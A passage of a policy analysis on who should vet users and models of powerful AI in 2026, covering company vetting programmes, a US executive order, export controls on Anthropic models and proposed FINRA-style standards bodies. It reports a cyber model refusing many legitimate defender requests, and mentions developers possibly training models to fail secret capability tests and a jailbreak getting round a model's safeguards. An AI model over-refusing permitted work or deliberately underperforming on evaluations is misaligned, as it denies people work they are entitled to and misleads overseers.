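| What must participants do? | Use the models only for authorised defence, secure their accounts and report suspected misuse; OpenAI hopes they will share discoveries |
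| In what order does access spread? | The most permissive models go to selected organisations first, with no public timetable for others |
| Who coordinates? | OpenAI |
| Who defines the rules? | OpenAI, which also monitors and enforces them |

OpenAI could improve the first three answers by publishing more. It cannot fix the other two alone, because the paper calls for the whole cybersecurity community to settle the rules through public debate. The paper suggests that existing public-private bodies could be used and that a new licensing regime is not necessary.

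They also warn that private selection can distort markets, since firms with early access gain an advantage over competitors without it. Comcast has a stake in this argument because it is a large network operator and could lose from being left out. But OpenAI's first list of 17 included no network operators, which suggests the worry is reasonable. OpenAI has since widened its reach by letting consultancies and security firms use the models on their clients' behalf, as its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains. The clients get protection, but the chosen firms keep control of the model and so have something valuable to sell.

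### What companies can see, and what they can earn

A company that hosts a model can watch what people do after it approves them, which an examiner or a licensing office usually can't. In September 2026, Anthropic announced five cases in which it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A check of these users' professions might well have counted in their favour, so it mattered that Anthropic could see how they used the model. But it acted voluntarily, and Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that there were no legal safeguards behind its decision.

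Companies can also change their rules quickly. OpenAI released three generations of cyber models between April and August 2026 and rearranged its tiers as it went. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models had frequently refused requests from many defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. After researchers complained, its successor completed 95.0%.

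OpenAI may have made that change to correct excessive caution that was leaving software unprotected, or to give paying customers what they wanted. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the same company sells the access, sets the standard and designs the test. OpenAI does sometimes put caution ahead of sales. Days earlier, it had delayed the release of Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

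Companies that certify their own customers still have a clear conflict of interest. An individual must have a paid OpenAI plan to qualify for Daybreak, and an institution must already be a customer to qualify for the biology programme, although OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee access to Daybreak. Competition also makes lenient vetting a selling point. CyberScoop described Daybreak as a more open rival to Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos.

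A company also has reasons to be careful, since an attack by one of its approved users would embarrass it publicly. OpenAI's August contract reduces the company's financial risk from such an attack. If a customer uses its approved access in a way that breaks the terms and harms someone else, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

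Companies may also have to judge their own competitors. OpenAI sells tools that find and fix flaws in software, and it decides which security firms may use its best cyber models. Anthropic vets biologists while building a biology laboratory and a drug programme, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Anthropic included Google, which makes competing models, in Project Glasswing. But a rival or critic refused access without explanation could not find out whether security was the reason.

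### The comparison with Boeing

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a company's employees certify on the public's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, but it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. In 2018 and 2019, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people.

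The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about serious problems and did not tell the agency. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay he found catastrophic. The report also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of these employees said they had experienced undue pressure.

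An AI company's reviewers work for a firm that gains from approving customers, so they might hesitate to refuse a large bank, just as Boeing's employees might have hesitated to delay an aircraft.

But Boeing's employees were certifying Boeing's own product, while Daybreak's reviewers certify its users. A company that wants to sell an aircraft has one design to get approved, and a refusal could cost it billions. An AI company loses almost no money by turning down a doubtful freelancer, so the pressure to approve should be weakest for unknown individuals and strongest for big customers. Its reviewers also face a harder question, because nobody can test a stranger's intentions the way engineers can test how an aircraft behaves.

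The other, less reassuring difference is that the FAA had delegated a public power to Boeing and could revoke it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide who may use their models because they own them. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers chose for this work, and made it illegal to interfere with them. A government that wanted to supervise the AI companies' reviewers in the same way would first need the legal authority to do it.

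## Government as certifier

The US government began to influence who could use the strongest AI models before it had any clear legal power to do so. In spring 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, the White House asked the company not to admit any more. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials were apparently worried that the wrong people would gain access to the model's hacking capabilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Anthropic could have ignored the request, since no law backed it, but refusing would have worsened its already poor relationship with the government.

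### The order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 replaced such requests with a procedure, at least on paper. The text in the Federal Register gave several agencies 60 days to set up these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is over the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials.
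3. If the model is over the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days.

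A developer can decline to take part, but it has no say over whether the NSA sets a threshold. According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the final decision. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their major models before and after release.

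The order also contains the clause that disclaims any mandatory licence for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. That clause only limits what officials may do under its own section of the order, and another section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The clause therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later.

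The administration may have conceded little with the disclaimer. According to Just Security, an online law journal, it would have needed to rely on a statute to create a mandatory permit lawfully, and the order does not invoke one. The journal expected the courts to stop any such attempt quickly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, focused more on the risk that the scheme would do too little. Major developers might decline to join, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about AI models on federal systems would make those systems a target.

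### Why export controls cut off everyone

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter directing it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

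US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A weapons maker can comply by checking the passports of a few hundred engineers. Anthropic had sold Fable to the general public and had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Because the directive took effect immediately, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover.

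The company disputed the reason for the controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details, but officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone asked Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

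Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, but finding and fixing flaws is what defenders want the model to do. The company also admitted that it could not make any model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no leading company could release one.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. By late June it had cleared about 100 American companies and their foreign employees to use Mythos, according to a reader's comment on *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* that cited the news site Semafor. It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported, and Fable was available again the next day.

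A company that knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check nationality. If companies checked every account, an export rule aimed at foreigners would lead to KYC checks on Americans too.

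### The clearance of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's announcement said only that the company had told the government who was participating. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that Sam Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A company that only sends officials a list is still the certifier, but officials who can strike names off the list share that role. *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, from the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, supports Altman's version. Citing Quartz,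 it reports that officials individually cleared roughly 20 partners.

RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not be the norm in the long run. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

Twelve days is well within the 30 that the order allows the government, but the order's timetable may not have applied. The agencies had not finished designing the framework, and OpenAI's partners already had the model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* pointed out that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it runs out. It recommended a maximum period, after which the company could release the model by default.

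In July, CNBC reported that the government also had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed the story, which relied on two unnamed sources. One said Gold Eagle, a new government clearing house for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and that the government did not approve releases.

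### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. Staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August. People briefed on those meetings described the contents to reporters, and most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

By this account, a covered frontier model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. This is looser than the order, which calls for a threshold based on a test of cyber capability. Open models are exempt, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review,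 with no single office in charge.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest AI companies, which had seen the rules, while most smaller and open-source developers had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The exemption for open models weakens this argument for developers who release them. But a small company with a closed model would still have to guess whether the government expected to see the model.

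The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the scheme in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. It was also unclear which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Any review the government now carries out has not kept the strongest commercial models from ordinary customers for long. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first, after it became the company's first model to cross OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went to paying subscribers on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

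### What the government controls

The government has affected several different decisions, and only some of them concern users.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who or what must qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The model |
| Who gets a covered model early | The developer and the government together | Organisations that want to be trusted partners |
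| When a model goes on general release | The developer, which has delayed at the government's request | The model and its developer |
| Whether foreigners could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12–30 June | The Commerce Department | Anthropic, which needed an export licence |
| Who can open an ordinary account after release | The company | The user, under the company's terms |

The second row is the closest to a user licence, but it applies to organisations and lasts only until general release. The order gives officials no role in assessing a freelance programmer who wants help finding flaws in hospital software. She applies to OpenAI, and the government affects her mainly by delaying the model or influencing what the company is willing to offer.

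### Is it licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that the government now sets the standards for the strongest models, influences who gets them early and decides when companies may release them, which together amount to licensing. Companies could refuse to cooperate, but what happened to Anthropic gives them a reason not to.

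Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reached a similar conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the order had established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He objected mainly that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, including the officials who would grant it. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter, although SmarterX reported that he was giving his own views.

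The administration replies that the order explicitly creates no licence, companies choose whether to take part, and officials do not approve releases. It can also defend the order's substance on security grounds. A model that finds flaws in widely used software could do great damage before anyone fixes them, and a few weeks' delay gives defenders time to do so. Conner himself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

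The argument treats two cases as one, but they need separate answers. The controls on Anthropic were compulsory and barred the company from serving foreigners without a licence, so they were a form of licensing. They lasted less than three weeks and covered two models.

OpenAI received only a request. Conner infers that it complied because it feared similar treatment. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI may also have thought that cooperating was the quickest route to a full release, which is the reason it gave. A company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill has reason enough to agree even if it doesn't believe in a specific threat.

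The system is voluntary under the order's wording, but that word poorly describes the choices the companies had that June. For a developer, the informal system may be worse than a licence. A company can read a licence's conditions in advance and can usually carry on until someone shows that it broke them. A company that has satisfied officials informally doesn't know whether its next model will satisfy them too.

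### The case for a public certifier

Unlike an AI company, a government agency authorized by statute could punish people who lie on an application. It could also make a refusal apply across the industry, whereas at present someone whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI.

A government agency can also draw on secret intelligence. Suppose a small security firm applies to OpenAI for access to a model that can build working cyberattacks. Its founders have valid passports and a plausible website, so the firm passes OpenAI's checks. The NSA may know from intercepted messages that the firm works for a foreign spy service. It might not be able to tell OpenAI how it knows, but it could keep the firm off a list of trusted partners.

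Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that private companies should not decide on their own how to deploy capabilities that affect national security. Voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions, he says, but they can't remove OpenAI's executives.

A government may also choose different beneficiaries than a company would. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. OpenAI's first list of 17 participants had no hospitals or electricity suppliers. Small utilities are unprofitable customers for an AI company, but an attack on one can cut off a town's water.

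Yet the government has interests of its own. In the spring it reportedly worried about computing power, partly because new Mythos customers would compete with federal agencies for it. Three days after the June order, the president told agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it protects American networks but uses software flaws to break into foreign ones. A company that used a new model to repair such a flaw would make the NSA's spying harder.

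Competence is another problem. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had played down the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS quoted him describing the result as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approvals. The AI industry is the obvious place to find those experts, but hiring from it raises worries about bias.

### Secrecy, favouritism and appeals

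Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret. If developers knew them, they could train a model to fail the test and avoid review. But officials could still publish which capabilities the test covers and what score triggers a review. They have even less reason to hide how they choose trusted partners. If a bank learned that it needed a security team of a certain size and hired one, it would have met that requirement legitimately.

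The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A place on the list can be worth a lot of money because a security firm with early access can find flaws that its competitors will miss. Without published criteria, a firm left off the list cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right connections.

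Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but the administration's record with Anthropic makes these scenarios harder to dismiss. The Defense Department has been fighting since February 2026 to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when officials restricted its models in June. The officials' concern may have been sincere, but outsiders have no way to check.

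A company or user who loses has few ways to object. By its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. The main export control statute also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim, such as one based on free speech. By contrast, a doctor whom the Drug Enforcement Administration proposes to bar from prescribing opioids can demand a hearing. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, which is easier for a company with its resources than for a small security firm.

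### Foreign users and allies

The June directive cut off access for all foreigners, without distinguishing a British bank or a Canadian hospital from a Russian criminal. Its terms also covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. It may help officials assess the risk of foreign espionage, but it doesn't help them identify an American who wants to extort money from a hospital. Restricting access by nationality also excludes allies who defend the same software. For example, a German engineer might find a flaw that endangers Americans too because both countries use the same operating system.

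The controls also caused diplomatic problems. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that they could persuade foreign governments and companies not to build on American AI. Days later, leaders at the G7 summit discussed the need for "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American technology companies (Axios, *Trump's shadow AI policy*, 2026). Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) pointed out that the policy worked against the administration's aim of exporting American AI.

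These governments wanted their own AI industries before June, so the controls were at most one cause. Foreign leaders also know they cannot easily do without the best models. But a hospital in Canada that relies on an American model to protect its network now has to plan for losing it without notice. When the White House completed its framework in August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

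### Putting the power into law

Several of the critics want the government to have more formal power. In the same statement that objected to the June directive, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in a statute. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose any use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. He names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

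A power of this kind would still apply only to models. It would let a rejected developer go to court, but would not give the same right to a user whom the government or a company had left off a partner list. To protect users, a law would also have to define who can become a trusted partner and entitle unsuccessful applicants to reasons and an appeal.

Congress might prefer to give the job to an independent commission that a president could not direct. It has traditionally let the president remove members of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. President Trump dismissed one of the commission's members, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without giving such a reason. The resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, put the limit in question, and in September 2025 the Court let him keep her out of office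 while it considered the matter.

The case matters little to the present scheme, because the president can already dismiss the Commerce Secretary and the NSA's director at will. Trump dismissed an NSA director in April 2025. The case matters much more to proposals like that of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, which called for an independent oversight body. If a president can dismiss the body's members at will, a member who refuses to license a company the president favours may lose the job.

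One response is to move certification outside government, and the Treasury has a plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Another is to write more protections into the law, such as published criteria, a deadline after which a model can go on sale, written reasons for decisions and a right to go to court. These would help applicants even if the president could fire the officials who judged them.

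## A certifying body set up by the industry

The Treasury's model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), decides who may work as a stockbroker in the United States. It is a private non-profit company, and the firms it regulates pay for it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to found a similar body for AI. Their plan covers testing AI models but not licensing people, which is a large part of FINRA's work.

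### How FINRA licenses a broker

FINRA's power goes back to a 1938 law, the Maloney Act, which allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their own members. One association registered the next year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to give up most of its business.

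FINRA's member firms pay fees based on their revenue, how many brokers they employ and how much they trade. With more than 3,000 members, no single firm can threaten FINRA by withholding money. People from outside the industry hold more board seats than people from inside it. The firms elect seven of the board members from the industry, with small firms and large firms choosing three each. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its decisions.

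Suppose a graduate wants to sell shares for a brokerage in Ohio. She would go through these steps:

1. She passes a general exam of 75 scored multiple-choice questions, which any adult can take.
2. A member firm hires her and files a form listing ten years of jobs and any criminal charges, bankruptcies or customer complaints. The firm has to check her answers and submit her fingerprints for an FBI search. A felony conviction in the past ten years normally rules her out.
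3. She passes a longer exam on the products she will sell. Only people with a sponsoring firm can take it.
4. FINRA and the state register her. The firm must supervise her, and she has to do further training every year.
5. Her record goes on BrokerCheck, a free public website that shows brokers' qualifications, past employers and disciplinary history.

If a broker cheats a client, FINRA can bring a case before a panel, which usually consists of a hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine her, suspend her or bar her from the business. She can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

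FINRA's licence is much stricter than the one in *The AI Driver's Licence*, since it also requires a background check and a supervisor, and it can be revoked. But it is for people who sell investments. Their clients, who are in the same position as an AI company's users, don't need a licence.

FINRA's rules on options, which are risky contracts tied to the future price of a share, are a closer match. FINRA requires the brokerage itself to look into a client's finances and experience and approve the account before the client can trade options.

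### From an essay to a Standards Authority

The plan for an AI version began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by the industry.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would share it up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough,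 the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Hassabis did not propose any check on users. The only people his essay suggests vetting are the AI companies' own key staff.

Hassabis said in an interview accompanying the essay that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He envisaged a board with an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models.

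Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan much like the one in the essay. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street would help the AI companies set the safety standards because financial firms feared AI-assisted cyberattacks. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's proposal. But nobody outside the administration knew who would pay for the Treasury's regulator, what it would test or what the SEC, whose expertise is in financial markets, would contribute. Two months later, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) described the regulator as answering to a Treasury official, so either the plan had changed or the accounts conflict.

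The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the companies with the strongest models, but the draft did not win enough support inside the government, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

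By then the companies were discussing a body of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. In *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, relayed a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had advised Trump against the idea.

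The fullest account of the planned body, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), is a summary of other reports. According to those reports, the three companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Certifying users is not on that list. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but after the draft order stalled they planned to go ahead without it. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of late September, the Authority had not started work, and the companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive but had not announced one.

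On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the AI companies at the White House. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a voluntary Joint Commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. Since Meta signed, Zuckerberg may have objected more to the proposed body than to outside checks. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

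### What it would need in order to license users

The Authority would have to take on a different kind of work to license security researchers or biologists the way FINRA licenses brokers.

| What FINRA has | The Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 | What licensing users would require |
|---|---|---|
| A law that makes firms join | No such law | A law, or an agreement among members, that restricted abilities go only to licence holders |
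| Exams and background checks | Standards for models, incident reports and auditors | A definition of the work that needs a licence, a practical test and a check of the applicant's record |
| A firm that supervises each broker | Nothing comparable | An employer or sponsor who answers for each user |
| A public register | Nothing comparable | A register that every member consults |
| Hearings, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | No published enforcement powers | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal to someone outside the Authority |

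The freelance programmer who maintains software for hospitals would struggle to find a sponsor. A broker's employer earns money from her work and can lose money if she breaks the rules. The freelancer has no employer, and a hospital that uses her free software has little reason to accept responsibility for everything she does with a hacking tool. An organisation such as the Linux Foundation might sponsor people like her, but it would need staff to supervise them. Without such a sponsor, the Authority would leave the same gap as OpenAI's programme, which generally keeps its most capable security models from individuals.

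The register would also have to work differently from BrokerCheck, which helps investors avoid dishonest brokers. Criminals could use a public list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking model to choose whose accounts to steal. The Authority could instead give each user a number that AI companies and employers could verify one at a time.

A shared register would stop people banned by one company for misuse from getting access through another. It would also make mistakes more harmful. The people whose access OpenAI removed by mistake could still try its competitors, but an error in an industry-wide register would have shut them out everywhere. The body would therefore need a better appeals process than any single company has now.

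A more modest scheme could follow the rules on options. The Authority could write a common standard for vetting, including what evidence a company must collect and what counts against an applicant, and leave each company to apply it. The outside auditors that the Authority plans to certify could then compare a sample of approvals and refusals with the standard. This scheme would need no exam or national register, and it fits the Authority's reported functions much better than a full licence does.

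### Expertise, speed and rivals

The main argument for an industry body is that the government does not know enough to do the job. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, makes this case in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He argues that the government has less expertise than the AI companies, that its procedures are either too slow or arbitrary, and that it is poorly suited to the long-term research that good tests require. He also argues that other countries might accept an independent body's findings more readily than the US government's.

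An industry body could pay the salaries that AI researchers expect. Hassabis gives this as a reason for industry funding, along with the cost of the computing power needed for large tests. These researchers could also help design a good licence. Someone who has spent years finding flaws in software knows what a competent researcher does and could write a practical test that a bluffer would fail, though that knowledge would help less with judging an applicant's intentions.

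An industry body may also have an advantage in speed, but that depends on how much government review its tests need. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter to begin with. FINRA must submit rule changes to the SEC, which normally has 45 days to decide but can extend the process to 240. If an AI body had to follow the same procedure for each new test, some tests would be out of date before they took effect. Congress could avoid this by having an agency approve the method for updating the tests and leaving the individual questions to the body's staff. This would be faster, but it would give the public less control over the details.

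Common rules also help companies that want to be careful. If OpenAI asks a security firm for proof of its clients' consent and Anthropic does not, the firm may take its business to Anthropic. A shared standard keeps members from winning customers through looser checks. It does not cover developers outside the body or open-weight models unless a law extends the rules to them. Hassabis would eventually apply his tests to open and foreign models too, but only before release.

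### Companies paying their own judge

The oldest objection to a body like this is that the companies would pay the people who judge them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell mortgage-backed bonds paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them. If one agency was strict, the bank could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

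The comparison is useful but inexact, because a bank could choose among several rating agencies, whereas the Standards Authority would be the only body of its kind, at least at first. Its weakness would be that only a few companies paid for it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the cost equally and one left over an unwelcome decision, the Authority would lose a third of its income. FINRA doesn't face that threat because it has thousands of members and its fees are compulsory.

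Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work into three parts with separate finances:

- **Standards.** A body decides what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies.
- **Infrastructure.** The companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering association that runs AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of serving the public test the models. The examples are RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights online.

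They would also have the companies commit money and access to their models for several years in a single agreement, so that no company could quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The access would include models a company uses only internally.

This arrangement would be an improvement on a single body that does everything with the companies' money. A company could refuse to pay for better testing tools, but it could not cut the salary of someone who wrote a standard it disliked. But the proposal doesn't identify who would supply the neutral funding. Governments and charitable foundations are the obvious candidates, and both can have views about which AI companies should succeed. The people who build the testing tools could also influence what the evaluators can measure.

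For user licences, the same division would mean that one body decides what a security researcher must know, another runs the exam, and a third judges the applicant. None of the three should depend on fees from successful applicants.

### The accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers a different precedent. In his account, accountants' own professional bodies founded a committee in London in 1973 to write international accounting standards, and it remained "a club" for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the founders separated the board that wrote the standards from the industry that paid for it. Board members became full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could join the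 board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

Gadinis wants a similar body to write standards for AI companies, and auditors to check that each company follows them. He wants to keep officials at a distance because, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A regulator that can veto a board member but cannot rewrite a standard gives the president less influence than one that approves every rule.

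The accounting history supports him on one point in particular, since the accountants had little reason to give up control until the SEC made recognition of their rules depend on it. The AI companies' founding documents may promise independence, but an outside body that can withhold something valuable is better placed to insist on it. For example, governments buying AI models could refuse to accept the Authority's certificates until its board met certain conditions.

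His model also has limits that the article's history leaves out. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments pressed the international board to relax a rule on how banks valued their assets, and it hurriedly did so. Paying board members full-time salaries had not protected the board from political pressure. It also took the accountants 28 years to move from a club to an independent board, which is far too slow for AI.

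Funding a standards body is less of an obstacle than it looks, because Congress could require AI companies to pay for it. Since 2002, American law has made listed companies pay a fee to support the board that writes US accounting standards, so none of them can stop paying because it dislikes a standard. A similar fee for AI companies would break the rule in Nguyen and colleagues' proposal against any industry money for standards, but it might be easier to achieve, and it would remove the main danger, which is that a company could threaten to stop paying.

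### Who sits on the board

The usual safeguard is a board with a majority from outside the industry, and FINRA's history shows why people want one. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, at investors' expense. The association that later became FINRA ran the market and was supposed to police it. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to enforce the rules and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

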